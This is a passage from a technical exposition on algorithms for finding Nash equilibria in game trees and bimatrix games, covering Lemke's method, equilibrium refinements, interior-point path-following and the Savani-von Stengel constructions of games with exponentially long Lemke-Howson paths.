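The Lemke-Howson algorithm does not apply directly to this problem. It starts at x = 0 and y = 0, which violates x(∅) = 1. For a game given as a payoff table, dividing each strategy by the opponent's payoff removes the only equation. A tree has an equation and a payoff variable for every information set, so there is no single number to divide by. The algorithm's first step also raises the probability of one pure strategy alone, but x(LS) cannot rise unless x(L) does too.

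In 1996, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used Lemke's method instead. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes the setup, which represents p and q as differences of nonnegative vectors and splits each equation into two inequalities. The covering vector consists of ones, so z₀ relaxes every inequality by the same amount. At the start, x and y are zero and z₀ is 1. Along the path, each entry of Ex may differ from the corresponding entry of e by up to z₀, so x need not be a realization plan until z₀ reaches zero.

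The method could still fail by ending in a ray. To exclude this, Koller and colleagues first subtract a constant from the payoffs at the leaves, so that A and B have no positive entries. Suppose that the path then ended in a ray, with every variable changing at a constant rate. Write Δx for the rates of x, and so on. Nonnegative variables cannot shrink forever, so their rates are at least zero. Since complementarity holds along the whole ray, the two rates in each pair have product zero. Adding these products gives

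−Δxᵀ(A + B)Δy + gΔz₀ = 0,

where g is the sum of the rates of x, y and the parts of p and q. It is positive unless the path is back on its starting ray. Neither term is negative, so Δz₀ = 0. With z₀ constant, Ex and Fy stay within a fixed distance of e and f, which keeps x and y bounded, so Δx and Δy are zero.

Only p and q could still grow. The slacks r and s must stay nonnegative along the ray, so EᵀΔp ≥ 0 and FᵀΔq ≥ 0. Multiplying these inequalities by any pair of realization plans gives eᵀΔp + fᵀΔq ≥ 0. But by complementarity on the ray, the same sum equals −gz₀, which is negative as long as the problem is unsolved, so the ray cannot exist.

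### Starting from any pair of plans

Von Stengel and colleagues carried the van den Elzen-Talman algorithm, in which the user chooses the starting strategies, over to trees. If x⁰ and y⁰ are the starting realization plans, the equations become

Ex + z₀e = e and Fy + z₀f = f,

r = Eᵀp − A(y + z₀y⁰) and s = Fᵀq − Bᵀ(x + z₀x⁰).

The current strategies x + z₀x⁰ and y + z₀y⁰ are now realization plans at every point of the path. They stay in a bounded set, which is enough to rule out a ray.

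Starting the method requires more care than in a table, because all the sequences of a best response must become positive together as soon as z₀ falls below 1. In the small tree, for example, the row player cannot move toward LT without also moving toward L. One way to handle this is to compute each player's best response to the starting plans by linear programming and build the first basis from the two solutions.

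In the small tree, suppose that both players start by choosing each move with probability 1/2. The path has three straight pieces:

| z₀ | R, LS, LT | l, r | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | LT and r are the best responses |
| 2/3 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 | LS becomes a best response |
| 2/3 | 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 | 1/3, 2/3 | l becomes a best response |
| 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | Equilibrium |

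The row player ends up choosing L for certain and then S with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4.

The starting point can determine which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In an example by von Stengel and colleagues, one equilibrium has payoffs 11 and 3 and another has payoffs 4 and 7/3. Lowering the starting probability of a single move from 1/3 to 1/8 makes the algorithm find the second equilibrium instead of the first. If the algorithm then starts at the second equilibrium but keeps the first starting plans in its equations, it finds a third equilibrium, which has index −1 and payoffs 4 and 3/2.

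### How many pivots it takes

To measure the cost, von Stengel and colleagues generated binary trees in which the players alternate and each knows every earlier move except the opponent's latest one. The payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 100. They solved each game from 100 starting points on a 400 MHz Pentium, once with the sequence form and once, where possible, with the payoff table after merging equivalent strategies:

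| Tree nodes | Strategies in the table | Dimension of the sequence-form LCP | Average pivots, sequence form | Seconds, sequence form | Seconds, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 16 by 8 | 52 | 46 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 127 | 16 by 128 | 100 | 94 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 255 | 256 by 128 | 196 | 192 | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| 511 | 256 by 32,768 | 388 | 398 | 49.8 | too large |
| 1,023 | 65,536 by 32,768 | 772 | 984 | 464 | too large |

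The number of pivots is close to the problem's dimension, although the ratio rises from 0.9 to 1.3 over these sizes. The simplex method usually needs a similar number on a comparable zero-sum game. Doubling the tree multiplies the time by roughly eight, partly because the integers in the tableau have more digits.

The table needs far fewer pivots, about 21 instead of 192 in the tree with 255 nodes, because one pivot can change a player's moves at many information sets at once. But each pivot updates a very large tableau. The table is faster for small trees, and the two methods take the same time at about 127 nodes.

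The pivot count was always odd in these experiments, and von Stengel and colleagues could not explain why. They also note that the good results are empirical and give no worst-case guarantee.

### Senseless moves where play never arrives

In the same experiments, 100 starting points led to 84 different equilibria on average in the trees with 511 nodes, but these produced only 14 different outcomes (probability distributions over the leaves). Equilibria with the same outcome differed only in moves that the players never carry out.

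The definition of a Nash equilibrium hardly restricts such moves. Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed the consequences in 1997 when they tested their game-solving system Gala. As Miltersen and Sørensen recount, an optimal strategy may guarantee a player $1 against an optimal opponent. If the opponent blunders and the player could win $10,000 at once, a player following the strategy may still play on for the original $1. The strategy is optimal by definition because a perfect opponent never makes that blunder, but the missed gain matters to anyone who wants to use the strategy against real opponents.

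One remedy is to choose a starting point that gives every move a positive probability. Von Stengel and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds a *normal-form perfect* equilibrium. As in a payoff table, each player's strategy in such an equilibrium stays optimal against some pattern of small mistakes by the opponent, and the starting plans determine the relative probabilities of those mistakes. This guarantee requires z₀ to leave the basis as soon as it can, even if the lexicographic rule would choose another variable.

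In two-player games, an equilibrium is normal-form perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Normal-form perfection would rule out passing up the $10,000 in the story above if taking it never lowers the player's payoff elsewhere, but it does not rule out all senseless moves.

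In the small tree, for example, the row player may start by choosing L and R with equal probability and S after L with probability 3/4, while the column player starts by choosing l with probability 9/10. Then R and l are the best responses and remain so until z₀ = 0. The algorithm stops at the equilibrium in which the row player ends the game with R and the column player would have answered L with l, so the row player gets 3 instead of 4.

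This equilibrium is normal-form perfect, yet l makes little sense. A row player who had chosen L would do best to continue with T against l, and the column player should choose r against T. The prior justifies l because, under it, a row player who chooses L by mistake then chooses S three times as often as T.

### Symbolic minimum probabilities

Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, closes this gap. At every information set, the player to move must choose optimally, allowing for small mistakes by the opponent but assuming no further mistakes of their own. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is normal-form perfect and also *sequential*, meaning that the moves at every information set are optimal given some consistent belief about how play got there.

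Miltersen and Sørensen compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium by requiring every sequence of k moves to have probability at least εᵏ, where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. They prove that as ε goes to zero, the equilibria of these restricted games lead to quasi-perfect equilibria of the original game.

In the small tree, this rules out the equilibrium with R and l. Suppose that R is strictly better than L, so that x(L) has its minimum, ε. If S and T are not equally good, the worse one has probability only ε², and the better one has the rest of ε. If T is better, the column player prefers r, which makes S better. If S is better, the column player prefers l, which makes T better. So S and T must be equally good, which requires y(l) = 1/3. But then L gives a payoff of 4 and R only 3, which contradicts the assumption that R is better. The only equilibrium left as ε shrinks is the one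 in which the row player chooses L.

The minimum probabilities also determine choices that a realization plan leaves undefined. In one optimal strategy for Kuhn poker, the row player always bets with the king, so the plan gives 0/0 for the probability of calling or folding after checking with it and facing a bet. In the restricted game, the player checks with probability at least ε. Folding a king is always worse than calling, so the sequence of checking and then folding has its minimum probability, ε². The probability of folding after the check is then at most ε²/ε = ε, which goes to zero, so in the limit the player always calls. To get this result, the program must divide before letting ε go to zero.

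Subtracting from each probability its minimum gives new variables that only have to be nonnegative. The matrix of the LCP stays the same, but its constants become polynomials in ε. The lexicographic rule already compares such polynomials to break ties, so an existing program for Lemke's method needs little modification. The perturbations that break ties must use higher powers of ε than the minimum probabilities, so that they do not affect which equilibrium the method finds.

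Selten's older concept, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, instead gives each *move* a minimum probability, so players also allow for their own future mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen show the difference with a one-player game. The player first chooses between L, which ends the game with payoff 0, and R, which leads to a second choice between l, with payoff 0, and r, with payoff −1. If every move has probability at least ε, choosing R risks a later slip to r, so the player must choose L. With minimum probabilities for sequences, "R, r" has probability ε² however often the player chooses R, so the player can choose either L or R.

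Jean-François Mertens constructed a two-player voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated strategy. This is a reason to prefer quasi-perfect equilibria, even though they may seem less cautious.

### Exact refinements for zero-sum trees

For zero-sum trees, the same minimum probabilities turn the linear program into one whose data depend on ε. The simplex method can solve it while treating ε as a symbol, but may take exponentially many steps. To get a polynomial-time algorithm, Miltersen and Sørensen replace ε with an actual number so small that the optimal basis is also optimal for every smaller ε. With n constraints and coefficients of size at most V, their value is

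½ · n^(−n−1) · V^(−2n−1).

For n = 100 and V = 10, this is 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰⁴, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish from zero. Exact arithmetic can represent it, but the numbers become so long that Miltersen and Sørensen themselves call the method impractical.

A much larger ε is often small enough. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) presents a method that finds such a value by trial. It solves the program for some ε and checks whether the optimal basis stays optimal as ε goes to zero. If not, it halves ε and tries again.

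The program checks whether certain functions of ε stay nonnegative close to zero. For each function, it computes the coefficients of a power series in order until it finds a nonzero one. The sign of that coefficient determines the sign of the function, since the later terms are negligible for small ε. When the basis passes, the program calculates the limit exactly. The number of halvings is at most polynomial, because the method must succeed once ε falls below a bound like the one above.

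The method finds both quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect equilibria. Farina and colleagues tested it on Kuhn poker, the slightly larger Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel. It solved trees with tens of thousands of nodes in a few minutes, up to four orders of magnitude larger than earlier algorithms could handle. These trees are still far smaller than that of Rhode Island Hold'em, which has billions of nodes. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, approximated an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

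It is unclear how much the refinements help in practice. Farina and colleagues cite 2014 experiments by Čermák and colleagues on two small poker games, with two models of how opponents make mistakes. Equilibria that merely avoided dominated strategies did as well as quasi-perfect ones. Farina and colleagues argue that this does not hold in general, because few strategies in poker are dominated. Almost any bad-looking move can pay off if the opponent makes a big enough mistake later.

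### The global Newton method on trees

The global Newton method also works with realization plans. Blum and colleagues describe a version in which each player receives bonuses for *terminal sequences*, after which the player has no further move. The probabilities of these sequences determine all the others, because the probability of a nonterminal sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of the sequences that extend it by one move at any one information set directly following it.

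The path equation stays the same, but its map R, which finds the strategy nearest to a vector w, is harder to compute than for a payoff table. In a tree, a single move may lead to several information sets, depending on what the opponent does. The probabilities at each set must add up to the probability of that move, which is itself unknown. Computing R therefore means solving a quadratic program that minimizes the squared distance from the realization plan to w, subject to the constraints of the sequence form.

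As long as the same constraints hold with equality, R is linear, so with two players the path again consists of straight pieces.

The structure theorem, however, does not carry over to trees unchanged. In the small tree, R together with any probability of at least 2/3 on l is an equilibrium. If the payoffs at the leaves change slightly, there is still an interval of such equilibria, with a slightly different lower limit. In the earlier picture of a sheet of cloth above a floor of games, this part of the sheet has one dimension more than the floor, so the sheet cannot be pulled flat.

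Govindan and Wilson's 2002 structure theorem for game trees avoids the problem by imposing minimum probabilities. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025) explain in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that the theorem applies to perturbed games and uses strategies that are essentially realization plans. If the row player must choose L with some small probability, the column player's response always matters, and the interval disappears. However, the path ends at an equilibrium of the perturbed game, which is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

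### Smooth paths with a logarithmic barrier

The global Newton path has corners where a sequence enters or leaves the support. Several recent methods avoid these corners by keeping every sequence in the support until the end.

Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, adds a logarithmic term to each player's payoff. For a parameter t that goes from 1 to 0, the row player maximizes

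(1 − t) · (expected payoff) + t · Σ (x⁰(σ) ln x(σ) − x(σ)),

where the sum runs over terminal sequences σ and x⁰ is a starting plan with only positive entries. The logarithm falls without limit as x(σ) approaches zero, which acts as a barrier against dropping a sequence. At t = 1 the payoff has no weight, and the maximum is at x = x⁰. As t falls, the payoff gains weight and the barrier weakens.

The effect on the LCP is simple. In place of the condition that x(σ) or its slack r(σ) is zero, the solution satisfies

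x(σ) · r(σ) = t · x⁰(σ).

Both factors are positive for t > 0, and setting t = 0 gives the original condition. Hou then expresses x(σ) and r(σ) as functions of a single new variable, much as one entry of w represents both a probability and a shortfall in the global Newton method. After a small random change to the equations, the solutions form a smooth curve from the starting plan to an equilibrium. A predictor-corrector method follows the curve until t falls below 10⁻⁴.

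Hou and colleagues use a similar barrier to find normal-form perfect equilibria for any number of players. They compare it with sequence-form versions of two older homotopies, Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure and its smoothed, logarithmic variant. Both papers test random three-player trees in which the players take turns and do not see the move just before their own. They generated 20 games of each size and used the same type of processor. A run failed if it exceeded a limit on time or iterations. For trees with two actions at each node, the median times in seconds, with failure rates in brackets, were:

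| Leaves | Barrier, Nash equilibrium | Barrier, perfect equilibrium | Linear tracing | Logarithmic tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 (0%) | 8 (0%) | 24 (5%) | 10 (0%) |
| 64 | 21 (0%) | 40 (0%) | 362 (20%) | 46 (0%) |
| 128 | 157 (0%) | 212 (0%) | none (70%) | 290 (25%) |
| 256 | 1,048 (25%) | 2,091 (20%) | none (95%) | 2,661 (25%) |

"None" means that more than half of the runs failed. The first column is from Hou, whose second variant of the barrier had similar times and failed in 15 percent of runs on the largest of these trees. The other columns are from Hou and colleagues. They write that the barrier method never failed, but they also report an 80 percent failure rate for it on trees with four moves and six actions each, where linear tracing failed every time.

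The ranking depends on the shape of the tree. On four-player trees with 40 moves in a row and two actions each, the barrier method took a median of 674 seconds and linear tracing took 1,234. With ten moves and ten actions each, linear tracing was faster, taking 511 seconds compared with 935, but it failed in one of the 20 games.

Both papers trace paths for a few small two-player games as illustrations, but their timed experiments use only games with three or four players and do not include the global Newton method. In the two-player trees that von Stengel and colleagues solved by pivoting, the same information is hidden from the players. Solving one with 256 leaves exactly took about 50 seconds on a computer from around 2000. The times are not directly comparable because a third player makes the equations polynomial, but these experiments give no reason to replace pivoting for two-player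 games.

The newest of these methods aim at still stricter refinements. In a *proper* equilibrium, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1978, players make mistakes that lose more payoff far less often than mistakes that lose less. Van Damme showed that a proper equilibrium of the payoff table yields a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree. In 2018, Farina and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether proper equilibria of game trees could be found efficiently. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) describes them in terms of sequences and gives two smooth paths that lead to one, including one that uses a logarithmic barrier. The convergence proof shows that the barrier path ends at a proper equilibrium but does not bound the path's length.

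## Games on which Lemke-Howson takes exponentially many steps

Lemke-Howson paths can be very long, even though every path must end and pivot counts on game trees are low. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed the first games on which the algorithm takes exponentially many steps for every choice of missing label.

Making every path long is the difficult part. An m by n game has m + n possible missing labels, and a user could try them all and stop at the shortest path. The classical bad examples for the simplex method don't help. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty deformed a cube so that the method takes exponentially many steps along its edges, but a single edge also joins the two ends of that path. Even if a game reproduced the long path, another missing label would give a very short one.

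### Choosing the polytopes first

A Lemke-Howson path depends only on which facets meet at which vertices and on the facets' labels, so one can choose two labeled polytopes first and then work out the payoffs. The polytopes must have a completely labeled pair of vertices. A change of coordinates moves this pair to (0, 0) and turns its facets into the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The payoffs are the coefficients of the remaining inequalities, scaled so that their right-hand sides are 1. Every other completely labeled pair becomes an equilibrium.

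Savani uses two ordinary cubes to show how much the labels matter. In the resulting 3 by 3 games, B is the identity matrix and A is the identity matrix with its rows in some order. That order determines whether the game has one, three or seven equilibria.

Savani and von Stengel use two *dual cyclic polytopes* because cubes are too simple in structure to produce the long paths. Dual cyclic polytopes have the most vertices possible for their dimension and number of facets. A cyclic polytope is the smallest convex body that contains f chosen points of the moment curve, which consists of the points (t, t², …, tᵈ) in d-dimensional space. Its dual exchanges the roles of vertices and facets, so each of the f points becomes a facet.

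### Bit strings and the Gale evenness condition

We can describe a vertex of a dual cyclic polytope by a string of f bits, with a 1 for each facet that contains the vertex and a 0 for each other facet. Every vertex lies on exactly d facets, so its string has d ones. David Gale showed in 1963 that a string with d ones represents a vertex exactly when the number of ones between any two zeros is even. For d = 4 and f = 8, the string 01101100 represents a vertex and 01110100 does not. Of the 70 strings with four ones, 20 satisfy the condition.

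The condition follows from the shape of the curve. A vertex of the dual corresponds to a facet of the cyclic polytope, which lies in a hyperplane through d of the f points, with all the other points on one side. On the curve, the equation of the hyperplane becomes a polynomial of degree d in t. This polynomial has at most d roots, so the d chosen points are its only roots, and the curve crosses the hyperplane at each one. Two of the other points are therefore on the same side exactly when an even number of chosen points lie between them on the curve.

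When d is even, a string that starts with an odd run of ones must also end with an odd run of ones, so we can treat the string as a circle on which every run of ones has even length.

Pivots are also easy to read from the strings. Leaving a facet changes its 1 to 0, which splits an even run of 1s into an even part and an odd part. The 0 just past the far end of the odd part then becomes 1, which makes that run even again. For example, leaving the first facet of 11110000 gives 01111000.

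### Twenty steps in a 4 by 4 game

In the d by d games, both polytopes have dimension d and 2d facets. The facets of the row player's polytope have the labels 1 to 2d in order. The column player's polytope has the same order with neighboring labels swapped in pairs, except that 1 and d stay in place. For d = 4, the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7.

With these labels, the game has only one equilibrium. To see why for d = 4, suppose that y has label 4, which is in position 4 of both strings, and x does not. If y also has a 1 in position 5, which is label 6, then x lacks label 6. The string of x then has zeros in positions 4 and 6, so position 5 must be 0 too. Since x lacks label 5, y must have it, and it is in position 6 of y's string. The ones after position 4 in y's string therefore come in pairs, and the same argument applies to positions 2 and 3. Together with position 4, such pairs would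 make a run of odd length unless position 1 is also a 1, which makes y's string 11110000. The string of x is then 00001111, and both players mix all four of their strategies. If x has label 4 instead, the same reasoning leads to the artificial equilibrium.

The path with missing label 1 begins as follows:

| Step | Label dropped | String of x | String of y | Label picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
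| Start | | 11110000 | 00001111 | |
| 1 | 1, from x | 01111000 | 00001111 | 5 |
| 2 | 5, from y | 01111000 | 00011011 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, from x | 01101100 | 00011011 | 6 |
| 4 | 6, from y | 01101100 | 00110011 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, from x | 00111100 | 00110011 | 4 |
| 6 | 4, from y | 00111100 | 01100011 | 3 |

The row player starts with row 1 and adds row 4 in step 3. In step 5, row 2 enters and row 4 leaves, although the equilibrium uses row 4. In total, row 4 enters three times and leaves twice. If no strategy ever left, eight steps would be enough, one for each strategy. This path takes 20 steps and visits 11 of the 20 vertices of each polytope. The two strings are equal after step 10, and the second half of the path is the first half in reverse, with the players exchanged.

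### Fibonacci numbers

The paths grow quickly because a long path contains copies of shorter ones, with constant bits inserted into the strings. Let A(d) be the path with missing label 1 in the d by d game. Let B(d) be the path with missing label 2d, with its first step and last two steps removed. In the 6 by 6 game, A(6) visits 89 vertex pairs. The first 34 and the last 34 are each a copy of B(6), and the 21 between them are a copy of A(4).

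Write d = 2n, and let aₙ and bₙ be the number of vertex pairs on A(d) and B(d). Let cₙ be the number on the part of A(d) that remains after the first copy of B(d). Savani and von Stengel prove that

aₙ = bₙ + cₙ, cₙ = aₙ₋₁ + bₙ and bₙ = aₙ₋₁ + cₙ₋₁.

For n = 1, the values are b₁ = 2, c₁ = 3 and a₁ = 5. The equations then give b₂ = 8, c₂ = 13, a₂ = 21, b₃ = 34, c₃ = 55 and a₃ = 89. These are the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The path A(d) has one fewer step than vertex pairs, so its length is aₙ − 1.

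Increasing d by 2 moves aₙ three places along the Fibonacci sequence. Far along the sequence, each number is about φ times the previous one, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. Each such increase in d therefore makes the path about φ³ ≈ 4.24 times as long, so its length grows in proportion to φ^(3d/2), or about 2.06ᵈ.

Other missing labels give shorter paths. If k is an even row label between 2 and d − 2, the path first behaves like the label-1 path of the k by k game and then like that of the (d − k) by (d − k) game. Its length is the sum of the two. This sum is smallest when k is in the middle, but even then both parts are exponentially long. In the 12 by 12 game, label 6 gives 88 + 88 = 176 steps. Paths for column labels split in a similar way, and among these labels 3d/2 is the best choice:

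| d | Longest path | Path with missing label 3d/2 | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 88 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 376 | 42 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,596 | 68 | 68 |
| 12 | 6,764 | 178 | 176 |

The length of the shortest path grows roughly as the square root of that of the longest, in proportion to φ^(3d/4), or about 1.43ᵈ. Lemke-Howson therefore takes exponentially many steps even with the best first label. In the 100 by 100 game, the shortest path has about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take 350 years at a million pivots per second.

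The long paths occur even without enormous payoffs, since the number of digits needed grows only polynomially with d. For d = 6, Savani and von Stengel give a version whose payoffs are whole numbers between −333 and 297. On this game, the algorithm takes 88 steps with label 1 and 16 with label 9. Reordering the rows of A but not those of B produces a game with 75 equilibria instead of one, more than the maximum of 63 that Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured for a nondegenerate 6 by 6 game.

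For larger d, the moment curve produces matrices that are very sensitive to rounding, so floating-point pivoting runs into numerical errors. Finding hard games that avoid these errors was still an open problem in 2006.

### Hiding the equilibrium from support enumeration

Support enumeration can solve these square games easily. Their only equilibrium uses every strategy, so a program that starts with the pair of full supports finds the equilibrium immediately.

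Savani and von Stengel therefore extend the construction to games with d rows and 2d columns. In every equilibrium of such a game, the row player still uses all d rows, but the column player uses only d of the 2d columns, so the program now has to find which d columns those are.

A support can be written as a string with a 1 for each column it contains and a 0 for each of the others. It belongs to an equilibrium exactly when the string consists of blocks of the form 00, 11 and 0110. For d = 4, this gives 13 of the 70 possible supports. As d grows, the number of equilibria is about 0.81 × 2.414ᵈ/√d, while the number of possible supports is about 0.56 × 4ᵈ/√d. Both numbers grow exponentially, but the fraction of possible supports that belong to an equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

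A program could still find an equilibrium quickly, because the first d columns form an equilibrium support and many programs would try them early. Shuffling the columns at random removes this advantage. A program that tests supports of size d in random order then needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ tests on average, which is about 17,000 for d = 20 and more than 10²¹ for d = 100.

Shuffling only renames the labels, so it does not shorten any Lemke-Howson path. The paths in the d by 2d game are nearly the same as those in the d by d game, with constant bits inserted for the extra columns. The shortest path still takes about 1.43ᵈ steps.

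The 2006 paper also claimed that an enumeration program could do no better even if it knew the block pattern. Savani corrects this in a later thesis. For d = 2, the pattern allows three supports out of six, and random testing needs an average of 1.75 attempts. A program that chooses its next test by swapping one column of a failed support needs about 1.69. Savani considers it unlikely that such methods reduce the number of tests to a polynomial, but does not prove it.

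Vertex enumeration might also be slow on these games, because every equilibrium is at least d edges from the origin in each polytope, and exponentially many vertices are that far away. But there are many ways to enumerate vertices, and Savani and von Stengel do not analyze them.

### Morris's paths and imitation games

Walter Morris had already found exponentially long paths of a related kind in 1994, but on a single polytope. This d-dimensional polytope has 2d facets, and each of the labels 1 to d occurs on two of them. A *Lemke path* starts at a vertex with all d labels, drops one, and keeps dropping the duplicate label until it reaches another vertex with all d labels. Morris used a dual cyclic polytope, whose facets for d = 6 have the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1.

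If aₘ is the length of Morris's path with missing label 1 in dimension m, then essentially

aₘ = 2aₘ₋₂ + aₘ₋₄.

The length therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 for every two dimensions, or about 1.55ᵐ overall. The shortest path, with missing label m/2, grows as about 1.25ᵐ. Morris wanted to show that Lemke paths cannot settle the Hirsch conjecture about distances on polytopes, and the paper did not mention games.

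Such a polytope describes a symmetric game with payoff matrices C and Cᵀ. The vertices with all labels, apart from the starting point, correspond to the equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. But the ordinary Lemke-Howson algorithm can end at other equilibria, and on Morris's games it stops after two or three steps at a pure equilibrium in which the players choose different strategies.

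Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky avoided this problem by using *imitation games*. In an imitation game, the row player's payoff matrix is C and the column player's is the identity matrix, so the column player gets 1 for choosing the same number as the row player and 0 otherwise. The column player's best responses to the row player's mixed strategy x are the numbers with the highest probability in x.

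In an equilibrium (x, y) of this game, every number in the support of y is therefore in the support of x. Every number in the support of x is a best response to y under C. So y is a best response to itself, and (y, y) is an equilibrium of the symmetric game. Conversely, if (y, y) is an equilibrium of the symmetric game and x mixes evenly over the support of y, then (x, y) is an equilibrium of the imitation game. The algorithm therefore no longer stops at equilibria of the symmetric game in which the players use different strategies.

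The Lemke paths carry over as well. In an imitation game, the row player's polytope is a cube, and a step on it only exchanges the label of a row for that of the column with the same number, or the reverse. The steps in between, on the column player's polytope, are exactly those of the Lemke path. Morris's construction therefore gives games with exponentially long Lemke-Howson paths from every first label, although these paths are shorter than those of the games with two dual cyclic polytopes. Like those games, Morris's games are square and have a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, so support enumeration again solves them at once.

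### Unit vector games

*Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2016) generalizes imitation games to payoff matrices that need not be square. The row player is the imitator. Each column of A has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, so exactly one row is a best response to it. B is arbitrary. Several columns may have the same best response, unlike in an imitation game.

Because A is so simple, one polytope contains all the information about the game. In the row player's polytope, we replace each column's label with the label of the row that is the best response to that column. Apart from the origin, the vertices that now have all the row labels are the row player's equilibrium strategies. Each Lemke-Howson path follows a Lemke path on this polytope.

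Some simple games are easy for Lemke-Howson but difficult for support enumeration. Suppose that each player picks a number from 1 to n. The row player wants to match the column player's number, while the column player wants to pick the number after the row player's, with 1 following n. In the only equilibrium, both players choose all n numbers with equal probability. A program that tests supports in order of size, starting with the smallest, must go through exponentially many pairs of supports before it finds this equilibrium. The Lemke-Howson algorithm adds one strategy after another and never removes any.

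To make games that are hard for both methods, Savani and von Stengel give Morris's polytope additional facets. The new game has m rows and 3m columns, where m is even. For m = 6, the best responses to the 18 columns, in order, are

6, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, then 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, then 6, 4, 5, 2, 3, 1.

An equilibrium uses six columns, one for each row label. By Gale evenness, these columns come in neighboring pairs, with the labels 6 and 4, 5 and 2, and 3 and 1. Each pair occurs once in each of the three blocks, so there are three choices for each pair and 3³ = 27 equilibria. In general there are 3^(m/2) equilibria.

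For m = 6, these 27 equilibrium supports are among 18,564 sets of six columns, and testing sets at random takes 663 attempts on average. A program could detect that every column of A occurs three times and choose one copy of each, which leaves 729 candidates and reduces the average to about 26. For large m, this search still takes about 1.73ᵐ tests. The additional columns do not affect the Lemke paths, which are the same as on Morris's original polytope.

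The table compares the four constructions, ignoring constant factors. The last column assumes that a program tests supports of the right size in random order:

| Construction | Size | Shortest Lemke-Howson path | Average number of support tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dual cyclic polytopes | d by d | 1.43ᵈ | 1 |
| Imitation game from Morris's polytope | d by d | 1.25ᵈ | 1 |
| Two dual cyclic polytopes, shuffled columns | d by 2d | 1.43ᵈ | 1.66ᵈ |
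| Unit vector game | d by 3d | 1.25ᵈ | 3.90ᵈ/√d |

### Fast methods for the same games

These examples are slow to solve with two particular algorithms, but anyone who knows how the games were constructed can solve them quickly. They do not show that finding an equilibrium is hard in itself, which is a question for complexity theory.

For the shuffled d by 2d games, Savani gives a method that takes d pivots. It starts at the origin of the row player's polytope, whose string is d ones followed by 2d zeros. Dropping label 1 turns the first zero into a 1. The label picked up belongs to the column that came first before the shuffle, so it shows where that column is now. Dropping label d then reveals the second column. Each later pivot drops the label of the column found two pivots earlier and reveals the next column. After d pivots, the method has found the original first d columns, which form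 an equilibrium support. If the rows are shuffled too, at most 2d + 1 pivots are enough. The method relies on the known order of the facets and is useless for other games.

The unit vector games built from dual cyclic polytopes have a more general shortcut. Finding an equilibrium means finding a second bit string that satisfies Gale evenness and has every label. Since the ones come in neighboring pairs, this is a matching problem on a graph that has a point for each label and connects two points whenever their labels are next to each other in the circular list of labels. A perfect matching, which is a set of connections that covers each point exactly once, corresponds to a string with all labels. The starting string gives one perfect matching, and the task is to find another. László Végh and von Stengel published an algorithm in 2015 that does this in nearly linear time. It finds an equilibrium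 of index +1, as a Lemke path from the origin would, without following the exponentially long path.

A different starting point might also help. All the long paths in these constructions begin at the artificial equilibrium, whereas the van den Elzen-Talman algorithm can begin at any pair of mixed strategies. Savani and von Stengel ask whether a version of Lemke's method with a random start would solve their games quickly on average, but leave the question open.

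## What complexity theory says about finding an equilibrium

No known algorithm finds an equilibrium of every bimatrix game in polynomial time, though nobody has proved that such an algorithm can't exist. Complexity theorists have proved that one would also solve many other problems that seem to have no fast solution.

### Why NP-hardness is the wrong test

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove that it is NP-hard, as with the forgetful players discussed earlier. NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though a "no" need not have one. For 3SAT, the proof of a "yes" is an assignment that satisfies every clause.

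Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the computational question is how hard it is to find one. Nimrod Megiddo observed in 1988 that this problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, we could quickly convert any formula into a game and quickly tell from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula is satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, the equilibrium would then serve as a short proof of unsatisfiability, since anyone could repeat the conversion, check the equilibrium and read off the answer. Most computer scientists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short proof.

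Equilibria are easy to check. If P = NP, meaning that every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find, then equilibria are easy to find too. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding them would therefore prove that P and NP differ. Whether P = NP is still open, and Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect AI to settle it soon.

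### Finding the end of a line

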